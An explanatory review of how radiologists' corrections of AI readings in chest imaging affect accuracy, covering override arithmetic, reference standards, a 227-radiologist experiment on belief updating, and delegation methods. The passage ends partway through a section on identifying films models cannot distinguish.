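# Expert correction of AI readings in medical imaging, and whether it improves results

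## What it means to correct an AI reading, and how the benefit is measured

AI models now help to read many hospital images, especially chest X-rays, mammograms and X-rays of suspected fractures. They are seldom used alone. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) point out in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that the tools US regulators have approved typically support a clinician's decision rather than replace it. The clinician compares the model's output with their own reading of the image and can change the output. Hospitals rely on this step to catch the software's mistakes. But a correction, meaning any change an expert makes to the model's output, can itself be wrong. Experts can change right answers as well as wrong ones, so one has to measure whether the errors they fix outweigh those they introduce.

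### From the X-ray machine to the decision

*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* (Damar and Yaman, 2026) studied 920 patients at an emergency department in Mardin, Türkiye. Each digital X-ray went to the hospital's image archive, where a commercial program, hChestXR, processed it automatically. The program scored each X-ray from 1 to 100 for eight findings, including pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), pleural effusion (fluid in the same space) and rib fracture. If a score was above 50, the program counted the finding as positive and drew a box around the suspicious area. The median time from exposure to output was four minutes.

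The program's maker does not publish its design, but *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network that does the same kind of job. Software first shrinks (downsamples) the film to 320 by 320 pixels. The network then gives a probability for each of 14 observations, and if a patient has both a front and a side view, it uses the higher probability. Irvin and colleagues trained it on their own public collection, also named CheXpert, which holds 224,316 chest radiographs of 65,240 Stanford Hospital patients. Software extracted the labels from the radiologists' written reports. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes the other collection that researchers use most, MIMIC-CXR, which holds 377,110 images from 227,827 examinations at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston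 and has the same kind of labels.

The software outputs a set of numbers, and the clinician decides what to do. That decision depends on the probability of disease, p, and on the harm done by ordering follow-up for a healthy patient (a false alarm) or missing a sick one. Follow-up is the better choice when p/(1 − p) is greater than the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, follow-up is better whenever p is above 10%. A radiologist may therefore accept a program's estimate of a 30% chance of disease and still order a scan, even though the program, with its threshold at 50%, marks the patient as negative. This is an override, which means a final decision by an expert that differs from the model's output.

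Clinicians also tend to have information the model lacks. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opacity, a pale patch on the film that could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points to pneumonia, and so to pus, while the absence of a cough makes blood from a cancer more likely. A model that receives only the image cannot make this distinction.

### Three places to step in

An expert can correct a model by overriding its final answer. For example, a radiologist sees "pneumonia" on the screen, disagrees, and reports no pneumonia. Most studies examine this kind of correction, usually through assisted reading, in which the expert sees the model's output before deciding.

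An expert can also correct an intermediate step in the model's prediction, if its designers have made that possible. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named findings, such as an opacity or an effusion, and then derives the diagnosis from them. The radiologist can change a wrong finding and have the model recompute the diagnosis. The radiologist only has to be right about what is visible on the image, but the model must then derive the right diagnosis from the findings.

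Finally, a hospital can delegate, assigning each film to the model alone, to the expert alone, or to the expert with the model. This requires a rule that predicts, from the model's score, which reader is likely to be wrong, but nobody has to spot a particular mistake.

### Scoring a reading

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls negative. In Mardin, CT scans (detailed cross-sectional X-ray images) showed a pneumothorax in 65 of the 920 patients. The program flagged 59 of the 65, a sensitivity of 90.8%. An emergency physician with ten years' experience, who read the same films without seeing the program's scores, found 33, or 50.8%. Among the 855 patients without a pneumothorax, the program gave a negative result for 853 and the physician for 832, for specificities of 99.8% and 97.3%.

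Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, was 99.1% for the program and 94.0% for the physician. A reader who called every film negative would have scored 92.9%, only 1.1 points below the physician. Where disease is uncommon, accuracy mostly reflects how often a reader is right about healthy people.

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes more sick patients test positive, but also more healthy ones. There is no natural threshold. *An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* (Arzamasov, Vasilev and colleagues, 2023) found that the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity was 0.23 for AI scores on chest radiographs and 0.60 for those on mammograms.

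Researchers use the area under the curve (AUC) when they want a measure that does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a reader or model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two sick patients score 0.8 and 0.4, and two healthy ones score 0.5 and 0.1. Three of the four possible pairs of a sick and a healthy patient are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC can also be calculated for people if they give graded answers. Arzamasov and colleagues asked radiologists to rate chest radiographs on a five-point scale, and their pooled ratings reached an AUC of 0.97, against 0.92 for the AI models. But patient care requires a decision about follow-up, and an expert with an excellent AUC can still set the threshold for that decision in the wrong place.

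### Who says what the right answer is

All of these figures need a reference standard, the answer against which researchers score the readings. Sometimes a better test can provide it. Damar and Yaman used CT because it is much more sensitive than a chest film. But a small pneumothorax can be plain on CT and invisible on the film, and missing it is then a limit of radiography, not the reader's fault. To account for this, radiologists for *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* marked each CT finding as visible or not visible on the matching film. Patients who get a CT are also a selected group, because doctors order one when they are worried. Three quarters of the Mardin patients had at least one of the eight findings, far more than would be expected among everyone who has a chest film.

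A biopsy can settle whether a patient has cancer. Arzamasov and colleagues counted a malignancy as present only if laboratory tests confirmed it, and as absent only if a follow-up examination was clear. For everything else, they relied on the agreement of two experts.

Studies of chest films very often fall back on expert judgment, and Agarwal and colleagues explain why. Most chest conditions have no definitive test. An enlarged heart, for example, can only be established by imaging, surgery or an autopsy. Where a good test does exist, patients tend to get it because a radiologist suspected disease, so the results are missing for the patients whose disease the radiologist overlooked. Agarwal and colleagues therefore used a panel of five chest specialists. Each specialist gave a probability for every condition in every patient, and a condition counted as present if the average was above 0.5.

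Panels of radiologists agree with each other more than single radiologists do, but they still disagree on some films. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two separate panels of three radiologists read about 1,100 chest films. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when readings are no more consistent than chance and 1 when they match perfectly. For an enlarged heart, alpha was 0.51 between two single radiologists and 0.66 between two panels voting by majority. For lung nodules, the figures were 0.18 and 0.37. Because most films were normal, even an alpha of about 0.3 meant identical answers on more than 70% of films. For fractures, agreement was highest, at 0.75, when a panel needed only one radiologist's "yes" instead of a majority, probably because a faint fracture is easy to overlook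 but hard to deny once somebody has pointed to it.

The source of the labels matters as much as the number of people who produce them. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had radiologists label X-rays from 650 Cambridge patients without any patient history and, separately, label the original written reports without the images. Of the 165 X-rays labelled positive for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) from the image, 123 were not labelled positive from the report. The label source also changed which models looked best. For one family of models, the ranking on atelectasis by image labels was almost unrelated to the ranking by report labels.

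If a radiologist overrides a model because the patient has a fever and a cough, a panel that knows the history may judge the override right, while one that has seen only the image may judge it wrong. Any count of good and bad overrides is therefore uncertain, most of all for findings such as nodules and atelectasis.

### The arithmetic of overrides

On a yes-or-no question an override flips the answer. If the model was wrong, the flip adds one right answer, and if the model was right, it takes one away. Where the expert goes along with the model, nothing changes. It follows that

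change in accuracy relative to the model alone = (right overrides − wrong overrides) / all cases.

In an invented example with 1,000 films, the model alone is right on 920 and a radiologist alone is right on 850. The same radiologist then reads the films with the model's output on the screen and overrides it 90 times. These overrides correct 30 errors and replace 60 right answers with wrong ones, so the final score is 920 + 30 − 60 = 890.

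| Who reads | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 850 | 150 | 85% |
| Model alone | 920 | 80 | 92% |
| Radiologist who sees the model's output | 890 | 110 | 89% |

For the same 90 overrides, a hospital will report a gain of four percentage points if it compares the radiologist's results with and without the model, but a loss of three points if it compares the assisted radiologist with the model alone.

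The radiologist in the example overturned 30 of the model's 80 errors (37.5%) and 60 of its 920 right answers (6.5%). She was almost six times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one, but her overrides still made the results worse. If A is the model's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the expert corrects and f the share of its right answers that the expert spoils, overrides help only when c(1 − A) > fA, or equivalently when c/f > A/(1 − A). For a model that is right 80% of the time, the expert must be more than four times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. At 92% accuracy the factor is 11.5, and at 99% it is 99. The same skill at spotting errors will therefore improve the results of a mediocre model but worsen those of a very good one.

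The number of overrides is, by itself, a poor measure of whether they help. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a model that is right two thirds of the time and a person who overrides it in one third of cases. The final accuracy is 100% if all the overrides fall on the model's errors, but 33.3% if they all fall on its correct answers.

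A rise in accuracy can also mislead. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with the help of a model that was right 75% of the time. Some participants also saw the model's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications. When the two assessments agreed, these participants followed the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Following a model that is usually right more often tends to raise a person's score, even if they are no better at telling good advice from bad. Only separate counts of right and wrong overrides can show whether they have improved at this. The task was not medical, but the same caution applies when a radiologist's results improve after the software is introduced.

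### Better than whom?

A claim that correction "improves results" can rest on any of three comparisons.

Most studies compare readers who have AI assistance with readers who don't. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists drew conclusions from the written findings of 500 brain MRI scans, first alone and then with a language model's suggestions. They changed 128 of their conclusions, 104 for the better and 24 for the worse. As with overrides, subtracting the harmful changes from the helpful ones gives the net gain, here 80 cases in 500, or 16 percentage points, over the radiologists' own first conclusions. This is good evidence that the model helped the radiologists, but it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on what the model would have concluded alone.

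Measuring what an expert adds to an AI reading requires comparing the assisted reader with the model alone. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* made this comparison for detecting bleeding inside the skull on CT. Radiologists with access to AI results were right in 99.5% of cases, and the AI programs alone in 90.1%. The programs raised 293 false alarms and the radiologists 4. Leaving the final decision to a clinician clearly improved on the AI alone, but the comparison included no unassisted radiologists, so it cannot show whether the AI contributed to the radiologists' 99.5% accuracy.

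Few studies measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on people working with generative AI in medicine and unrelated fields. Of the 1,955 results they extracted, only 171 came with a score for the AI alone. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The same three researchers found this pattern with mostly older kinds of AI in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), where they called an improvement on the human alone "augmentation" and an improvement on both the human alone and the AI alone "synergy". The averages cover very different tasks and should not be read as a forecast for radiology, but they show how easily a study can report success when it leaves out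 the AI's own score.

The remaining measure is the best possible result from combining the radiologist's judgement with the model's output. Agarwal and colleagues estimated it for chest radiographs. Their model alone had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists who took part, and showing its output to the radiologists did not improve their performance on average. A statistical formula that optimally weighted the radiologist's unassisted judgement and the model's probability reached 0.88. The radiologists' judgement therefore added a little to the model's, but this gain was lost when the radiologists combined the two themselves.

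The Mardin figures allow a similar estimate in counts. Over all eight findings, the program's sensitivity was 73.0%, its specificity 97.0% and its accuracy 93.0%. Damar and Yaman then simulated a rule that counts a finding as present if either the program or the physician reports it. Sensitivity rose to 90.0% and specificity fell to 90.0%. Treated as overrides, the physician's extra positives would have corrected about 210 misses and created about 430 false alarms among 7,360 answers, lowering accuracy by three points to 90%. An arbiter who always sided with whichever of the two was right would also reach 90.0% sensitivity, but with 99.5% specificity and about 98% accuracy. That eight-point difference in accuracy is the most that good judgement about discordant cases, those on which expert and model give different answers, could add to the simulated rule, and no real reader could achieve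 all of it.

Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, but few clinicians would. Damar and Yaman note that a missed pneumothorax is far more dangerous than an unnecessary second look. Two false alarms for each extra case found may well be acceptable in an emergency department, even though accuracy falls. The same rule would do worse in a clinic where fewer people are ill, because there would be fewer misses to correct and more healthy people who could receive false alarms.

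### Accuracy and what happens to patients

All of these measures describe readings. A better reading helps a patient only if somebody acts on it, the action differs from what would have happened anyway, and the difference matters to the patient's health. In Mardin, a 25-year-old man came in short of breath, and within two minutes the program had scored his film 91 for pneumothorax. CT confirmed the pneumothorax 71 minutes after the film, and he was admitted. The study's physician later read the film as negative. Although the program caught what the physician missed, the patient had his CT either way, so the case cannot show that an earlier warning would have changed his treatment or recovery. Damar and Yaman say that neither the program's accuracy nor its speed is evidence of clinical benefit.

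Most experiments on correction use old images, so the readers' decisions cannot affect the patients. To find out whether patients fare better, researchers have to randomly assign current patients to one way of reading or another and follow them over time. In breast screening, they can count the cancers found after an all-clear result, the treatments women go on to have and, with enough women and enough years, the deaths. More accurate readings do not necessarily improve these outcomes. A correct reading that finds a slow-growing cancer can leave a woman worse off if the cancer would never have troubled her but the treatment harms her.

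## The experiment with 227 radiologists reading chest radiographs

Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest radiographs from past patients, sometimes with and sometimes without a model's predictions on the screen. Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues (2025) publicly released the data as Collab-CXR in *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*. To their knowledge, it is the largest dataset in radiology for comparing people who use AI with people alone or AI alone.

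### What the radiologists saw and did

Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists the films under four conditions: alone, with the model's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The history included the referring doctor's note, vital signs and laboratory results. Some notes were detailed, such as a request to check a 74-year-old woman for rib fractures, pneumonia or effusion after a fall that nobody saw, while others contained only the word "trauma".

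The predictions came from the CheXpert network. Radiologists saw only its probabilities, with no box or arrow on the image. Before they started, they looked at 50 example films with the network's predictions and read how well it had done in earlier tests. They also had to answer a set of questions correctly, including one that tested whether they knew that the network doesn't use the clinical history.

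The radiographs came from 324 patients of Stanford's health system, and the network had not trained on any of them. The five chest specialists who set the reference standard worked at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and each had at least ten years' experience. They read every radiograph with the clinical history.

For each finding, the radiologists moved a slider to give the probability that it was present. Unless they had ruled the finding out, they also said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity, where something other than air fills part of the lung, and cardiomediastinal abnormality, which affects the heart or the central part of the chest. Agarwal and colleagues measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's answer, which counts as 1 for present and 0 for absent. A radiologist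 who gives 0.30 to an opacity that the panel ruled out has an error of 0.30.

They assigned the films in three different ways.

| Design | Radiologists | What each radiologist read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 films, 15 in each condition, none of them twice |
| 2 | 33 | 60 films, each in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 films without predictions, then the same 50 with predictions |

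In design 1, radiologists could not remember a film from an earlier reading, but the design cannot show how a radiologist's opinion of a film changes when the prediction appears. Design 2 can show this, but a radiologist might remember a prediction from an earlier session. Agarwal and colleagues checked for this and found that radiologists' readings moved towards a prediction on the screen, but not towards one they had seen weeks before. In design 3, the unassisted reading always came first, so no prediction could have influenced it, but a change on the second reading may partly come from looking at the film again. The average effect of the predictions on error did not differ clearly between the three designs.

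### Closer to the model, but no more accurate

The model's overall AUC of 0.85 was higher than that of 78% of the radiologists, but its relative performance varied widely by finding. It did better than 89% of them on atelectasis and 69% on airspace opacity, but only 43% on pneumothorax. The optimal combination of radiologist and model had an AUC of 0.88, which would have beaten 86% of the radiologists.

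With the film alone, radiologists' probabilities differed from the model's by 0.21 on average. Seeing the model's predictions cut this gap by 18.3% but brought the radiologists no closer to the panel. Their error averaged 0.226 with the film alone, and the predictions changed it by an estimated +0.003 (standard error 0.004), which makes an average improvement of more than about 2% unlikely. The clinical history did reduce error, by 0.009, or 4.0%.

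Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI predictions, or roughly six seconds per film. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, likewise finds longer average times with AI, and notes that the recorded time includes looking at the output and entering answers as well as thinking about the diagnosis.

The radiologists moved towards the predictions of a model that was better than most of them, but they did not improve on average because gains in some cases and losses in others nearly cancelled out. When the model put the probability of a finding below 0.2, radiologists who saw the prediction gave assessments closer to the panel's. When the model gave a probability in the middle of the scale, their assessments moved further from the panel's, and more of their follow-up decisions were wrong. Predictions above 0.8 were too rare to support a firm conclusion.

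The predictions also seemed to help radiologists who had been unsure on their own, and to harm those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This pattern is weaker evidence, because somebody who gives an unusually confident answer on one reading will tend to give a less confident one on the next, with or without a model. If researchers sort films by the first reading, they may mistake some of this drift for an effect of the AI. Sorting by the model's prediction avoids the problem.

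The losses at middling predictions are the more puzzling half of the result. A radiologist who weighed all the evidence correctly would not, on average, do worse after seeing an AI prediction, because they could ignore a useless one. At least some radiologists must therefore have made mistakes in combining the AI's prediction with their own reading.

### Two weights

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of belief updating, based on earlier work by the economist David Grether:

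reader's final odds = (likelihood ratio of the prediction)^b × (reader's own odds)^d

Odds are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.20 means odds of 0.25. The reader's own odds come from reading the film without the model's prediction. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the model's evidence as how many times more often the model gives this prediction to films with the finding than to films without it. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the finding, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it.

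The exponents b and d are the weights the reader gives to the model's prediction and to their own judgement, respectively. An exponent of 0 means the reader ignores that source of evidence, and 1 means they give it full weight. If both exponents are 1 and the likelihood ratio is right, the formula is Bayes' rule, the correct way to combine evidence. A reader shows automation neglect if b is smaller than d, because they give the model too little weight relative to their own judgement. If b is larger than d, the reader shows automation bias.

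The estimates came from designs 2 and 3, where the same radiologist read the same film with and without the model's prediction. Across 11,420 such pairs, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, which means radiologists gave the model's evidence about a quarter of the weight it should have had and gave their own judgement nearly full weight.

Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of an opacity at 0.20, which is odds of 0.25, and the model's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 6. The correct updated odds are 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, or a probability of 0.60. With the estimated weights, the ratio of 6 shrinks to 6^0.26 = 1.59, and the radiologist's own odds become 0.25^0.88 = 0.30. Their product is 0.47, or a probability of about 0.32. The radiologist has moved less than a third of the way from 0.20 to the correct probability of 0.60.

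The difference can change whether a patient gets follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues used the radiologists' follow-up recommendations to infer how bad they considered a false alarm compared with a miss. For the two main findings, the median estimate was about half as bad, which makes follow-up worthwhile above a probability of one third. The patient in the example would therefore get follow-up at 0.60 but not at 0.32, which is just below the threshold.

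### How a prediction can make a reader worse

Underweighting a prediction wastes good evidence, but it doesn't explain why anybody would do worse with the prediction than without it. A reader who gives full weight to their own judgement (d = 1) and too little to the prediction (b between 0 and 1) ends up with a probability between their starting point and the correct one. If this partial move crosses the threshold for follow-up, the full move would have crossed it too, so a perfect reasoner would also have changed any decision that this reader changes. An individual patient may still be worse off, but over many patients the reader's decisions will be no worse on average than without the prediction.

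A reader who overweights the prediction can make a worse decision with it than without it. Suppose the starting odds are again 0.25 and the prediction is weak, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The correct odds are then 0.375, a probability of 27%, which is too low for follow-up. A reader with b = 2 arrives at odds of 0.56, a probability of 36%, and orders a follow-up that the evidence doesn't justify. But the radiologists' estimated b was far below 1, so this kind of overweighting does not describe the average reader.

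The guarantee for underweighting holds only if d is exactly 1, and the estimate of 0.88 is measurably lower. A d below 1 pulls every answer a little towards 0.50. Even an uninformative prediction would move the radiologist in the example from 0.20 to 0.23. Agarwal and colleagues treat 0.88 as close enough to 1 and look elsewhere for the main cause of the losses.

The researchers point to signal dependence neglect, which means treating the model's output as independent evidence although it comes from the same image the expert has read. How much evidence a prediction adds depends on what the reader already knows. In an invented example, 15% of all films show an opacity, compared with 30% of the films to which the model gives a probability of 0.30. On its own, a prediction of 0.30 is therefore evidence for an opacity, with a likelihood ratio of 2.4.

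Suppose a radiologist sees a suspicious shadow on a film and puts the probability of an opacity at 0.50. The model has processed the same shadow and usually gives such films a probability above 0.30, so a prediction of 0.30 is a reason for doubt. If only 40% of films rated 0.50 by the radiologist and 0.30 by the model have an opacity, the radiologist should go down to 0.40. A radiologist who remembers only that 0.30 is high for an average film will go up instead, to 0.56 with weights of 0.26 and 0.88. No positive weight on the prediction can correct this, because the radiologist treats evidence against an opacity as evidence for one.

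The opposite case is double counting. If the shadow led both the radiologist to suspect disease and the model to give a high probability, that probability adds little to what the radiologist already knew. A radiologist who treats it as an independent second opinion becomes too confident.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this explanation by sorting the unassisted readings into three groups. For each reading, they compared the strength of the prediction by itself with its strength once the radiologist's own judgement was known, which showed where a reader who overlooked the overlap would go wrong. They then measured how the error changed when radiologists saw the prediction. In the table below, a minus sign means less error, and the ideal reader follows Bayes' rule with the correct likelihood ratio.

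| A reader who overlooks the overlap would move | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Change for an ideal reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, and no further than justified | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| In the right direction, but possibly too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| In the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |
| Average, weighted by share | 100% | +0.002 | −0.077 |

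Smaller losses on three quarters of the readings cancel out a large gain on the other quarter. The ideal reader gains in all three groups. The losses in the last group matter most for explaining the result, because neither correct updating nor simple underweighting can produce them.

The groups depend partly on the unassisted reading, so some of the differences between groups may come from chance variation between two readings. To reduce this problem when estimating the weights, Agarwal and colleagues used other radiologists' readings of the same film. They compared three versions of the updating model using the J-statistic, which is lower when a version fits the data better. It was 3.25 for the version in which readers overlook the overlap, 32.22 for the one in which they allow for it on the finding in question, and 29.27 for the one in which they allow for it on the other findings as well.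 Only the first version reproduces what happened when the AI's prediction lay between 0.2 and 0.6, where radiologists who saw it raised their probabilities on average, while an ideal reader would have lowered them.

The chosen version predicts the direction of each effect correctly but underestimates most of the sizes. For the first group in the table, it predicts an improvement of 0.018, while the actual improvement was 0.095. It describes average behaviour and doesn't show what radiologists were thinking. They may have reasoned badly, or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI works.

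Part of the ideal reader's gain of 0.077, about a third of the usual error, has nothing to do with AI. Radiologists tended to give probabilities that were too high, averaging 0.23 for findings that the panel considered present about 15% of the time. When Agarwal and colleagues rescaled each radiologist's answers to match how often the panel confirmed them, the error with the film alone fell from 0.226 to 0.187. The rescaling used the panel's answers to the same films, so the improvement looks larger than it would on new films, but it suggests that radiologists could close a good part of the gap with the ideal reader by using the probability scale better.

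### Would another panel, task or model change the result?

The results so far treat the panel's answers as correct. To see how much the results depend on those answers, Agarwal and colleagues also scored each reading against the consensus of the other participating radiologists. This consensus agreed with the panel on about 89% of answers, but the model's lead disappeared under it. The model beat only 43% of radiologists when the consensus came from readings with the clinical history, and 48% when it came from readings of the film alone. On the nearly three quarters of cases where the panel's average was clearly different from 0.5, the model beat 61%.

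A consensus of participants reflects their own reading habits, so they are bound to score better against it than against a panel from another hospital. But the claim that the model was better than most radiologists still depends on whose readings are treated as correct.

The claim that the predictions brought no real average benefit is much more robust. The most favourable alternative used the panel's average probability instead of a yes or no, and the predictions then reduced error by 0.006, about 3%. The least favourable used the participants' consensus from the film alone, and the predictions then increased error by 0.019, about 9%. None of the alternatives showed a gain close to the one available to an ideal reader.

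The benefit of the clinical history is less certain. The panel had read the history, so radiologists who had also read it were more likely to agree with the panel, and the 4.0% figure partly reflects this. The history brought no improvement when readings were compared with the consensus of participants who saw only the film. It may still be useful, because if a cough makes pneumonia more likely, a standard that ignores the cough is worse than one that includes it.

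Another doubt is that the radiologists set sliders and made the follow-up decision themselves, whereas in a hospital they write a report in words and another doctor usually decides on treatment. The distance from the panel's answer is also an awkward measure, because it rewards extreme answers. If the true chance of an opacity is 20%, the accurate answer of 0.20 has an expected error of 0.32, while an answer of 0 has an expected error of only 0.20. The follow-up decisions don't have this problem, and they too got worse when the model's prediction was uncertain. The pattern also held when Agarwal and colleagues replaced each probability with the midpoint of a verbal category such as "unlikely" or "possible", and when they rescaled the probabilities.

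The rescaling did change the estimate of automation neglect, which is the difference between b and d. With rescaled values of the radiologists' own judgements in the updating model, b rose to 0.60 and d fell to 0.64, so the difference nearly vanished. The version in which readers overlook the overlap still fitted much better than the other two, although all three fitted far worse than before. The evidence for signal dependence neglect is therefore stronger than the evidence that radiologists give the AI only a quarter of the weight it deserves. The estimate of a quarter depends on taking the slider positions literally.

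Nobody's health depended on the answers, and radiologists may take less care in an experiment than at work. Two checks provide evidence against this. A random subset of the participants in designs 1 and 3 could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, and the bonus made no detectable difference to their error. Agarwal and colleagues also compared the participants with the Stanford radiologists who had first reported the same films for real patients, using software to sort the Stanford radiologists' written reports into positive and negative findings. Each group disagreed with the panel on about 19% of answers.

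These checks suggest that the participants made a normal effort. However, the experiment could not recreate the fear of a lawsuit, which might make a radiologist reluctant to rule out something that the software has flagged. Agarwal and colleagues considered a simple version of this idea, in which radiologists report whichever probability is higher, their own or the model's. Radiologists following this rule would never lower a probability after seeing a prediction, but the participants did so when the model predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, and they gained most in these cases.

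The model's age is harder to deal with. CheXpert, which dates from 2019, gives only probabilities, does not use the patient's history, and works from a smaller copy of a radiograph that the radiologists could enlarge. A current model might outperform far more than 78% of the radiologists, and it might provide explanations or mark the suspicious area. Reanalyzing the old readings cannot show how radiologists would respond to such a model, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to generative AI.

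Distrust of an old model probably doesn't explain the participants' results, though. In the survey at the end, only 16% thought the model inaccurate, and only 13% thought it unlikely to help in practice. Underweighting a better model would also sacrifice more accuracy, because more good evidence would go unused. The radiologist's evidence and the model's will overlap as long as both come from the same film, however good the model is.

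Radiologists in design 2 worked with the predictions in four sessions, and the effect on their error did not clearly change from one session to the next. They might still learn to handle the overlap with more practice, since a few hours over some months is little compared with daily use. Agarwal and colleagues call for longer studies and for experiments with training.

### Who gains from the predictions

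About 48% of the radiologists were more accurate on average with the AI predictions. If a hospital could identify them in advance, it could show the predictions only to them. Experience seems the obvious way to identify them. Beginners might gain more because they make more mistakes, or veterans might gain more because they know when to disagree with the predictions.

Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of 140 of their radiologists, which found that years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict, alone or together, who would benefit from AI assistance. Accuracy without assistance did not reliably predict this either, although radiologists who were more accurate without the AI predictions generally remained more accurate with them.

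Measuring radiologists' unassisted accuracy and their improvement with AI on the same films can make AI appear to help weak readers, even if it helps nobody. A radiologist who had bad luck on the first reading will look both weak and much improved. The 2024 analysis avoided this error by measuring skill on one set of films and improvement on another. When it deliberately used the same films for both, a strong but false relationship between skill and improvement appeared.

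Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, offers a reason why skill alone predicts so little. To benefit from advice, a radiologist needs to have mistakes to correct and to know when their own judgement is unreliable, but those who make more mistakes can be worse at recognising when they might be wrong. Martin therefore measured how often each of the 227 radiologists agreed with the panel when unassisted, and how closely their average confidence matched that accuracy. A radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of five percentage points.

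Accuracy alone was only weakly related to improvement, and the relationship just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). When the analysis included both accuracy and how realistic the radiologists' confidence was, each was related to improvement. Among radiologists with equally realistic confidence, those who were one standard deviation less accurate improved by 0.69 percentage points more. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was one standard deviation more realistic improved by 0.49 points more. Years of experience may be a poor indicator of either trait, and an even poorer one of the combination.

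These are only associations, and they are not robust. The association with realistic confidence was no longer statistically significant when Martin used either of two other measures of realistic confidence. In a subsample of 140 radiologists, neither association was significant. Both are also small compared with the variation in improvement from film to film, which had a standard deviation of more than nine points.

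Martin's overall averages look slightly more encouraging than those of Agarwal and colleagues, but they are weak evidence of whether the predictions helped anybody find disease. Accuracy was 90.09% without the predictions and 90.61% with them. Martin counted every probability above 0.5 as a yes and included all 15 findings for which the model gave predictions. Most of these findings are rare, so a radiologist who answered no to everything would have scored roughly 94%, based on the frequencies that Agarwal and colleagues give.

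Other researchers can check such results because Collab-CXR is public. Moehring and colleagues included the radiologists' probabilities for 104 findings, the time they spent on each film, a log of their clicks and the separate answers of the five panel members. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes Collab-CXR as the only public dataset suitable for its purpose, deciding when a model should hand a case to a person and when it should offer that person guidance. Its researchers had to simulate the radiologists who received guidance when they repeated the test on two larger collections of chest films, because nobody had recorded real ones.

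In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) also use recorded readings by radiologists with and without AI. They start from the observation that a person's answer depends on what the screen shows. A hospital therefore has to decide whether to ask a radiologist about a film and, if so, whether to show the radiologist the model's prediction first. Agarwal and colleagues similarly conclude from their own results that most films should go to the radiologist alone or to the model alone, as long as radiologists combine the evidence as these 227 did.

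## Dividing radiographs between radiologist and model

Many of the 227 radiologists lost accuracy when they combined a model's prediction with their own judgement. A hospital can avoid this by having the radiologist read some radiographs alone and the model read the others. Neither can then correct the other's mistakes, so delegation helps only if the hospital can tell beforehand, usually from the model's output, which radiographs a radiologist would read better than the model.

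### Films that models cannot tell apart

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose a way to find such films. Suppose two patients have identical X-rays, but only one has atelectasis. A radiologist who can reliably tell which one does must have information that the X-ray doesn't contain. Identical X-rays hardly ever occur, so Alur and colleagues look instead for films that a chosen class of models cannot tell apart. The method has four steps.

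1. Choose the class of models. It can be a few existing programs or every possible model of a certain type.
2. Sort the films into groups within which no model in the class gives predictions that are more than weakly related to the diagnosis.
3. Within each group, test whether the radiologist's answers are related to the diagnosis.
4. Where they are, fit a simple formula that turns the radiologist's answer into a probability of disease, and use it for new patients who fall into the group.

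The second step requires that, for every model f in the class,

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α within the group.

Here X is the image, f(X) is the model's prediction, and Y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. The covariance, Cov, is zero when two quantities have no linear relationship, and α is a small tolerance. If Ŷ is the radiologist's answer, Alur and colleagues prove that in each group

error of the formula + 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of any model in the class + 2α,

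where error means the average squared distance from Y. The more closely the radiologist's answers follow the diagnosis within a group, the larger the guaranteed gain. If they are unrelated to it, the formula gives them no weight.

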